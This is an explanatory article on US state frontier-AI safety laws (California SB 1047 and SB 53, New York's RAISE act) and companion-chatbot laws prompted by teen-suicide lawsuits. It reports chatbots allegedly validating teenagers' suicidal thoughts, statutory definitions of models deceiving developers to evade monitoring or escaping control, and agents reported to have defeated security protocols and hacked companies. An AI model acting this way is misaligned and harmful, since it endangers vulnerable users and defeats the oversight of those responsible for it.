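# Frontier AI safety laws and companion-chatbot laws in the US states

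## Two kinds of harm and the first state bills, to mid-2025

Since 2025 several US states have passed two kinds of law on artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier safety laws require the companies that train the largest general-purpose models to publish plans for reducing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise alarms. Companion-chatbot laws apply to companies that offer the public chatbots that users may come to treat as a friend, partner or confidant. These laws aim to prevent harm from the conversations themselves, especially to minors. The two kinds of law began as separate bills by different authors and rest on quite different evidence.

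### A blackout and a conversation

An attacker who lacks the skill to shut down a regional power grid could use a capable AI model to find the weak points in its control software and write out the steps. Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind the first frontier bill, was thinking of this sort of case in 2024. Speaking to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, he asked whether the state would let large models make it "even easier and smoother" to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon.

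The other case is real. Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. According to his parents' lawsuit, he had discussed suicide for months with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide*, 2025).

In an attack on the grid, a person outside the company intends the harm and the model adds to that person's skill. The Raine complaint instead alleges that the chatbot's own replies caused harm over a period of months, with no outside attacker. Interaction-level harm here means harm that arises in a person's conversations with a chatbot, including encouragement of self-harm, sexual content for a minor and emotional dependence.

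The two kinds of harm also differ in how many people a single event can hurt. A long blackout could hurt thousands. The frontier laws now in force define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed type. Chatbots harm people one at a time. The total might still be large because so many teenagers use them, but separate conversations do not count as a single incident, so harm from chatbots does not meet the threshold however common it becomes.

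Everyone would notice a blackout caused by an AI model, although the model's role might stay hidden. Until one happens, legislators have no cases to count and must rely on tests and forecasts. Harm from a companion chatbot can develop in private conversations, and a family may learn of it only afterwards, from messages left on a phone. By then, however, there is an identifiable victim and a written record of what the chatbot produced, which is much more evidence than anyone has of harm to the grid.

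The two kinds of harm also differ in which company could have prevented them. A developer trains a model. An operator makes a chatbot available to users in a state, whether or not it trained the underlying model. Preventing the grid attack is mostly up to the developer, which can test for dangerous hacking skills before release, train the model to refuse, and guard the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. A chatbot's operator sees messages as they arrive and can interrupt the conversation. The Raine complaint stresses this ability. As quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, it alleges that OpenAI "had the ability to identify and stop dangerous conversations" and already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

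OpenAI is both a developer and an operator. A start-up that rents another company's model and gives it a name and a personality is only an operator, so laws written for developers don't cover it. The frontier laws also exclude it because they set a size threshold. They define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they put their heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

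### The legal tools

Both kinds of law use the same few tools. The mildest is disclosure. A developer may have to publish a safety plan explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and an operator may have to tell users that they are not talking to a human. Disclosure costs a company little, and it works only if somebody reads the information and acts on it. A conduct rule requires or forbids an act. It may prohibit a developer from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, or an operator from running a companion chatbot without a crisis protocol, which is a procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help. Under an incident reporting rule, a company must tell the state when something has already gone wrong. The frontier laws require reports of critical safety incidents, which the statute lists. In an independent audit, an outside body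 checks whether the company is complying with the law.

Under many statutes only the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, can sue, so enforcement depends on that office's staff and priorities. A private right of action lets injured people sue under the statute themselves. It suits interaction-level harm fairly well because there is an identifiable injured person. For a catastrophe, people could use it only after the disaster the law was meant to prevent. Families can also sue without an AI statute, under the ordinary law of negligence and defective products, as the first families to sue did.

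A bill that passes both chambers of a state legislature goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Legislators can override a veto, which in California and New York takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a further option for New York's governor, who can negotiate changes to a bill, called chapter amendments, with the legislature at the time of signing. The final law may therefore differ a good deal from the bill the legislature passed.

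Federal law could preempt, or override, these state laws. In June 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, according to Government Technology's *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study*. No such moratorium was in effect when California and New York legislated later that year. In December 2025 a presidential executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states with the loss of federal money. The law firm Nelson Mullins points out that an executive order lacks the preemptive force of an act of Congress, but the order leaves states unsure which of their laws will survive.

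### SB 1047 and the veto

The frontier AI safety bills start with California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) of 2024. Wiener wrote it, advocacy groups including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action co-sponsored it, and it used concepts from the White House's 2023 executive order on AI, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. The legislature passed it at the end of August 2024.

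The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in the means to shut it down completely, and write and publish a safety plan that included its testing procedure and the conditions under which it would order a shutdown. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm" and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

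After a model's release, the bill required its developer to undergo an independent audit every year from 2026, submit an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, and report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. It also barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who reported dangers. Owners of large computing clusters had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. A new nine-member state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would approve the regulations that updated the thresholds.

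The grid case closely fits the bill's definition of critical harm. The definition included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, whether a model carried out the attack or gave "precise instructions" for one. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30% for repeat violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

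Much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, fought SB 1047 (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected first to the size threshold. He argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller specialized models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them. He wanted any such law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

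The first two objections conflict. One is that the bill covered too few models, and the other is that it covered too many uses. A bill that satisfied both would have had to regulate applications, which was not what Wiener set out to do. The size objection did not last, since SB 53, the narrower frontier law that Newsom signed exactly a year later, also starts at 10^26 operations. Newsom's concessions look more important in hindsight because they left room for another bill, provided it came with better evidence. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, rejected the view that California had no role in national-security risks, and allowed that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did nothing.

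### The expert report of June 2025

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leading figures in the field to help the state (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Three of them led the working group that followed: the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its findings on 17 June 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which takes no position on any particular bill but offers principles under the motto "trust but verify".

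The report begins with the problem that had defeated SB 1047, which was how to legislate against a harm that nobody has yet seen. Following an international scientific review, it sorts AI risks by how strong the evidence is. The evidence is clear for scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and privacy violations. It is "unclear but growing" for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems. Harm from conversations with companion chatbots is on neither list. The report argues that policy may still rest on prediction, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. It draws historical comparisons with tobacco and oil companies, which had evidence of harm that the public and its representatives lacked.

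The report therefore recommends that developers disclose more about their safety practices, security and testing before release. In 2024, an index of 14 major developers gave them average scores of 34% for openness about training data, 31% about how they reduce risks and 15% about their models' effects once in use. Because companies can disclose only what they know and have reasons to present it favourably, the report also recommends legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models. It proposes a government system for reporting adverse events, modelled on those for aircraft and vaccines, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. The list of reportable events should start short, since trivial reports overwhelmed past systems. Under-reporting is also a risk, as some evidence suggests that compliance is low even when reporting vaccine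 reactions is mandatory.

The report partly addresses Newsom's concern about thresholds. It recommends that legislatures choose whichever threshold matches their purpose, whether that is company size, training cost, the model's measured abilities or its effect in the world. A threshold based on the number of users, one of the report's examples, would cover a popular chatbot running on a small model, which a compute threshold would miss.

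The evidence for frontier AI safety laws had also grown stronger since the veto. Google had said that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, meaning that a version within months might be able to significantly assist high-impact attacks. OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that they were needed. These are the companies' own assessments, made under test conditions, and none of them records an actual attack, but they come close to the trajectory analysis that Newsom had asked for.

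The report acknowledges that transparency does not guarantee accountability, and it addresses the charge of "transparency washing", in which disclosure substitutes for change. It treats disclosure as a starting point that also needs outside verification. In California politics, the report had a more practical value because it gave a governor who had rejected shutdown switches and release bans a list of measures, drawn up by experts he had chosen, that left companies free to decide what to release.

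### New York's RAISE bill

New York acted before the report came out. State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE, in March 2025, and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly. The first draft resembled SB 1047 in much of its wording and included an annual independent audit and protection for employees who raised alarms. The version the Senate passed on 12 June contained neither provision.

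The amended *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to "large developers", companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. They had to publish a safety plan, review it yearly and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant damage of at least $1 billion or at least 100 people killed or seriously injured. New York thus kept the conduct rule that California's governor had just rejected. Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, which expressly created no private right of action. The penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts that SB 1047's percentage-based penalties would produce at that bill's threshold.

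The amendments also narrowed the bill less visibly, through the definition of critical harm. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model committing what would be a serious crime with "no meaningful human intervention", whereas the March draft had allowed "limited" intervention. Neither draft includes SB 1047's separate item for attacks on infrastructure. The definition could cover a model that broke into the grid on its own, but apparently not one that coached a human attacker through the same break-in, although Wiener had used that case to explain why such laws were necessary.

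Promoting the bill in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), Gounardes asked, "Would you let your child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags?" He then asked why parents would let a child use powerful AI without basic safeguards. But the bill had no rule about children, and no harm to a single child could reach its threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a heavily negotiated version in December 2025.

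### Two deaths and two lawsuits

The line of companion-chatbot laws began with a lawsuit filed in federal court in Florida less than a month after Newsom's veto. Sewell Setzer III started using Character.AI, an app on which users talk with invented characters, in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024, at age 14, according to The Root's *Mom Says ‘Game of Thrones’ AI Chat Bot Drove Her Son to Suicide*. ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself* reported that the lawsuit describes months of growing isolation and highly sexualized conversations with a chatbot named after a television character, and says he spoke openly to it about suicidal thoughts.

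His mother, Megan Garcia, filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024) in October 2024 against the app's maker, its two founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet. She sued for wrongful death, negligence and breach of Florida's law on unfair trade practices, among other claims. The complaint focuses on design, alleging that AI developers deliberately give their systems human-like qualities to blur fiction and reality and so gain a foothold in the market. In later testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) listed the features she blamed: human-like mannerisms, replies that constantly mirror and validate a child's emotions, encouragement of long conversations, and a memory that builds a psychological profile. On 21 May 2025 the judge let most of the claims go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). At that stage a judge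 decides whether a claim is legally possible and leaves the facts for later.

Adam Raine's parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four of the suit's seven claims are product claims. They allege defective design and failure to warn of the danger, each under both strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, and negligence. The parents allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts and became his confidant, and that OpenAI put profit above safety when it launched the version he used. These are allegations, as Garcia's are. One difference that matters for lawmakers is that Character.AI sells companionship, while ChatGPT is a general assistant whose conversations with Adam, by the family's account, became personal only gradually.

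### The first chatbot laws

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* traces lawmakers' interest to these incidents and lawsuits, and to parents who testified before state legislatures. The Setzer case came early enough to have influenced New York. The Raine suit came after New York and Utah had acted, so it could have influenced only California's decisions that autumn.

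In March 2025, five months after Garcia sued, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel introduced *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025) in the New York State Assembly. The bill would have required a protocol for users who spoke of suicide, self-harm, or harming others physically or financially, and would have let people injured by a violation sue. A version without the provisions on harm to others and private lawsuits became law that spring as part of the state's omnibus budget act. It took effect on 5 November 2025 as article 47 of the General Business Law.

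The article's first section, the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by combining memory of earlier sessions to personalize the exchange, unprompted emotional questions, and ongoing dialogue on personal matters. The next, *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), makes it unlawful to offer a companion without a crisis protocol. The operator must make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a service such as the 988 crisis line. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) also requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours after that. The New York State Senate's *Enforcement* (2025) lets the attorney general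 seek up to $15,000 a day, which goes to a suicide prevention fund.

These duties apply to users of every age. In a crisis, the text expressly names only detection and a referral, and it does not require the operator to end the conversation, alert a parent or change the design features that Garcia complained of. The definition also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general assistant could argue that its product is one of those, or that it never asks emotional questions unprompted. New York seems to have had products like Character.AI in mind, but it is much less certain that the law would have covered Adam Raine's conversations.

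Utah's 2025 law, HB 452, covers mental health chatbots, whose users are looking for help and may mistake the chatbot for a human therapist. Its main requirement is that users be told the chatbot is AI before they can use its features, and again if they ask. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, only bills on companion chatbots required safety protocols that year. Utah's law addresses the risk that users mistake a chatbot for a person, so it would have done little for a teenager who already knew he was talking to a program.

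Different legislators wrote the frontier AI bills and the companion-chatbot bills. In New York, Gounardes and Bores sponsored RAISE, and Vanel sponsored the companion bill. In California, Wiener wrote the frontier bills, while Senator Steve Padilla and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote the chatbot bills of 2025, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) records. The votes overlapped more. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists 48 Assembly members in favour of SB 1047, including Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks, who together wrote a further chatbot bill in 2026. In the autumn of 2025, Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, had to decide on Wiener's new bill and the chatbot bills by Padilla and Bauer-Kahan.

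## California's frontier law of September 2025: safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers

Wiener's new bill, SB 53, left out the parts of SB 1047 that would have let the state interfere with a model's development or release: a shutdown mechanism, duties before training, a yearly independent audit and a ban on releasing a dangerous model. An analysis for the California Assembly called its approach "very light-touch". The Senate gave it final approval 29 to 8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September. The law, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026.

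### Newsom's reasons for signing

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) told the Senate that the bill built on the expert working group's report, which had given California a roadmap for regulating frontier AI "prudently and proactively". He said the bill would make the state better able to monitor and respond to serious incidents. He thought California could offer a blueprint to others while there was no comprehensive federal policy. If the federal government later adopted standards at least as protective, he wanted state law aligned with them so that companies would not face duplicate or conflicting rules.

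When Newsom signed SB 53, he had the working group's report, which he had lacked when he vetoed SB 1047, and the new bill required much less of developers. The objections in his veto message don't explain why he signed this time, since SB 53 also covers only the largest models and does not take into account the setting in which people use them. His signing letter does not mention SB 1047.

The companies' positions had also shifted. Anthropic endorsed the final version, and OpenAI and Google did not oppose it, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported that Meta called it "a positive step". But some of the largest companies spent millions on a last-ditch campaign against the bill, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. *California's AI Safety Law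 Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to industry lobbying.

Supporters of SB 53 made the same argument Gounardes had made for RAISE in New York. More than 20 technology and youth-safety groups wrote to Newsom that if social media had started with such guardrails, "our children could be living in a safer, healthier world". Like RAISE, SB 53 has no rule about children.

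### Which companies the law covers

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets two thresholds, one for computing and one for revenue. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A company that used 8 × 10^25 operations at first and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would have exceeded the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. A company that lightly adapts somebody else's frontier model seems to stay outside the law, because the definition depends on the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use.

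A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. A small laboratory inside a high-revenue group therefore counts as large, while an independent start-up that spends a billion dollars on training but sells little does not. Brookings estimates that there are roughly five to eight large frontier developers.

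The duties divide as follows.

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model | Every frontier developer |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Every frontier developer |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | Every frontier developer |
| Leave safety staff free to report dangers, and tell them their rights | Every frontier developer |
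| Write, publish and follow a safety plan | Large frontier developers |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to the transparency report | Large frontier developers |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers |
| Make no materially false statement about following the safety plan | Large frontier developers |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns | Large frontier developers |

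The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under that clause. The whistleblower rules have their own remedies, which employees can use against a frontier developer of any size.

### Catastrophic risk, element by element

Most of the act depends on its definition of catastrophic risk, which is narrower than the phrase suggests. The risk must be foreseeable and material, which excludes remote or purely speculative dangers. It must also arise from the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model. This covers the risk that a stored model is stolen, as well as development and use inside the company before any customer has access. The company's activity need only "materially contribute" to the harm, so the definition can apply even when a criminal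 is mainly to blame.

The risk must also be of harm on a large scale, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage or losses above $1 billion. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of shares does not count, so investors' losses in a stock-market panic set off by an AI model would not qualify.

All of this harm has to come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

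- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statute's definition requires both the scale of harm and conduct of these kinds. The Future of Privacy Forum lists them as alternatives, which would make the definition much wider.

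The definition has three exclusions. The first is risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form from another source. That source can't be another general-purpose AI model, so a developer could not excuse its own model's instructions for making a weapon by pointing to a competitor's chatbot. The second is lawful activity of the federal government, and the third is harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

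Like New York's amended RAISE bill, this definition does not cover a model that only guides a human attacker through shutting down a power grid. Even if the blackout killed hundreds of people, it would count only if the model had carried out the attack more or less alone or had also escaped someone's control. The definition excludes such help even though the legislature's findings name AI-enabled hacking as a concern and Brookings gives attacks on power grids as an example of catastrophic risk.

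### The safety plan

A large frontier developer must publish a safety plan on its website and review it at least once a year. The plan must describe how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies if so, and how it reviews these assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. It must also cover the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, the response to critical safety incidents, and the internal governance that makes sure staff carry out the plan. The plan must explain how the company takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice, when it updates the plan, and how it addresses risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

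The company decides what goes under each of these headings. The act does not set the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous or the safeguards it then needs. It requires a company only to describe its approach to using third parties, although Brookings writes that safety plans must include independent assessments. A company that rarely uses third parties could apparently comply by saying so.

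The plan is binding because the law requires the company to "implement" and "comply with" it. If a developer promises that outside biologists will test each new model before release, then skips the test to meet a launch date, it would break the law, even though a competitor that never made the promise could legally skip the same test. This turns voluntary commitments into legal duties, but it also gives company lawyers a reason to keep the commitments few and loosely worded.

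A large developer that makes a material change to its safety plan has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Nothing in the law's text stops it from lowering its standards, and it seems able to work under the weaker plan for up to a month before the public finds out. The requirement to justify the change publicly still has some value, because journalists, competitors and employees can compare the two versions.

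### Transparency reports and internal use

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the safety plan. A company can put all this in the "system card" or "model card" that many developers already publish with a new model.

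Companies may black out material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

The act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for developing or testing the model. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months without publishing a transparency report. But every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office also receives the incident reports.

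The law bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their safety plans. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. The ban covers more than the required documents, so it could apply to a blog post or an interview with the chief executive.

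### Critical safety incidents

Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

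Developers must report stolen weights or loss of control if even one person is injured, but without an injury they usually don't have to. If a foreign government copied the weights of the most capable model in California, the developer would not have to report the theft unless it led to an injury or to one of the other listed events. Only the item on deception requires a report before any harm occurs, and it has several conditions. A model that broke into another company's systems without deceiving its own developer would not meet them.

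The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may review the public's.

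Reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and from 1 January 2027 it must produce an annual report with anonymized totals. The public will learn roughly how many incidents the office reviewed, but perhaps not which companies had them. The legislature justified the exemption by saying that releasing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

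The federal route that Newsom praised applies only to incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standards instead. If it fails to follow them, it also violates the California law.

### Penalties

A large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety plan. The amount depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million each. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The law leaves open whether a breach that lasts several weeks counts as one violation or many, which could affect the total penalty more than the cap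 does.

Only the attorney general can bring the case, so a victim of an AI-assisted attack cannot sue under these provisions, though the act leaves existing rights under other laws alone. A developer that published everything the law requires, told the truth, followed its plan and reported on time would owe no penalty under SB 53, even if its model had caused a catastrophe.

The act also overrides city and county rules adopted on or after 1 January 2025 that govern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A separate part sets up a 14-member group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but only if the legislature provides the money.

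### Who can blow the whistle

The state has no inspectors inside the laboratories, so it depends heavily on employees to learn whether a company follows its published plan. The whistleblower chapter protects only "covered employees", the small number who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This clearly includes someone on a team that tests whether models can help make bioweapons. It probably doesn't include an engineer who works on training speed and sees the test results.

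The July 2025 version also protected contractors, according to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025). The final text refers only to employees, although the Future of Privacy Forum's summary includes contractors. Dropping contractors substantially narrowed the protection, because outside specialists who test models under contract may know as much about the dangers as employees do.

A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act's transparency rules. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a danger or violation, but does not have to be right. The act protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It does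 not list journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives incident reports. Employees can also use the state's existing whistleblower hotline.

A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for such a report, or use a policy or contract to prevent one. For example, a confidentiality agreement that barred a safety researcher from speaking to the attorney general about these matters would be unlawful. The developer must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through notices at work or in writing once a year.

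Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief, which is easier to show than reasonable cause. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This would make it hard for senior management to claim they were unaware of the reports.

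An employee who suffers retaliation can sue without waiting for the attorney general. The employee must first show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. The court can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues. When deciding whether to issue that order, the court must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. The company can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

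California already had a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, which covers employees whatever their job. According to the legislature's summary of SB 53, section 1102.5 bars employers from preventing or punishing an employee's report to certain bodies if the employee reasonably believes it discloses a violation of the law. SB 53 expressly preserves that law, including the right of employees outside the safety teams to report violations of the new act.

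The new chapter adds the most protection when a model is dangerous but nobody has broken a law, which could easily happen because SB 53 sets no safety standard. For example, a company's safety plan might have no test for a newly discovered danger. The new chapter would protect a safety researcher who reported the danger to the attorney general, but a colleague in product design who sent the same report might have no protection under either the new chapter or the older general law. If the company had broken a promise in its plan, however, that would violate SB 53, and the colleague could rely on the general law.

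### The burden on developers

Some critics of SB 53 think it asks too much of developers. The Future of Privacy Forum reports the argument that the requirements could be unduly burdensome and hold back innovation. Brookings adds that some venture capital investors feared extra costs even for start-ups the law doesn't cover, if customers and investors came to expect the same paperwork from them. Fixed thresholds might also encourage companies to stay just below 10^26 operations or arrange their affairs to avoid the revenue threshold.

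There is little evidence that the law imposes a heavy burden. It applies to few companies, lets them reuse documents they already publish, and caps penalties at a level that a large developer could easily pay. Anthropic said that the requirements largely matched what it was already doing. The thresholds may need to change, and the act requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions and recommend any updates each year, starting by 1 January 2027. An earlier version would have let the attorney general revise the definition of a large developer by regulation, but under the final version only the legislature can change it.

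The California Legislature wrote in its findings that the major developers had already adopted safety plans voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Companies can also drop voluntary plans when competition gets tougher. SB 53 makes a modest but real change by making it harder for them to do so quietly.

### Disclosure without a safety standard

The other camp thinks the law requires too little. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates the act against ten principles on a four-level scale. The highest score it gives is "partial", for security, transparency and cooperation. Safety, accountability, governance, reliability and human-centred design score "vague", and data stewardship and explainability score "absent". Safety scores low because the act does not ban deploying a dangerous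 model, and accountability because it does not require an audit. The analysis concludes that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions", but that managing catastrophic risk requires demonstrated abilities and verified compliance.

SB 53's zero for data stewardship is weak evidence about how well it addresses catastrophic risk, because the act was not meant to cover intellectual property in training data. The phrase "disclosure of intentions" also understates the law, since companies must follow their plans and the attorney general can enforce that duty. But the main criticism is right, because a company can comply fully with SB 53 and still release a model that it knows to be dangerous, provided that its plan allows this and it does not lie.

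Defenders reply that nobody yet knows enough to write good safety standards. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which making rules too early may lock in bad policy, but waiting too long leaves people exposed. On this view, SB 53 is partly meant to produce evidence for later laws. Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, also co-led the expert group whose advice the act follows, and has since joined Anthropic.

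This is a good argument for a disclosure law, but only if the law collects the right information, and the list of critical safety incidents makes that doubtful. In September 2026, State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) referred to AI agents that had defeated their developers' security protocols and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. In the order, Newsom asked for advice on widening the definition of critical safety incidents to cover recently reported cases of this kind, which suggests that the existing definition does not clearly cover them. Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that California must make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

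### The missing outside check

The working group's motto was "trust but verify", but SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. The companies write their own plans, run their own tests and summarize the results. The act doesn't require anyone outside the companies to check the summaries, and it gives no state office the power to enter a laboratory and repeat a test. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the group's three leaders said only that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

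California partly filled this gap in September 2026 with SB 813, a law by Senator Jerry McNerney. The state will approve independent verification organizations, which can assess AI systems for safety risks. The scheme is voluntary (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). No developer has to undergo an audit, but a court may treat one as relevant if someone later sues over harm (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

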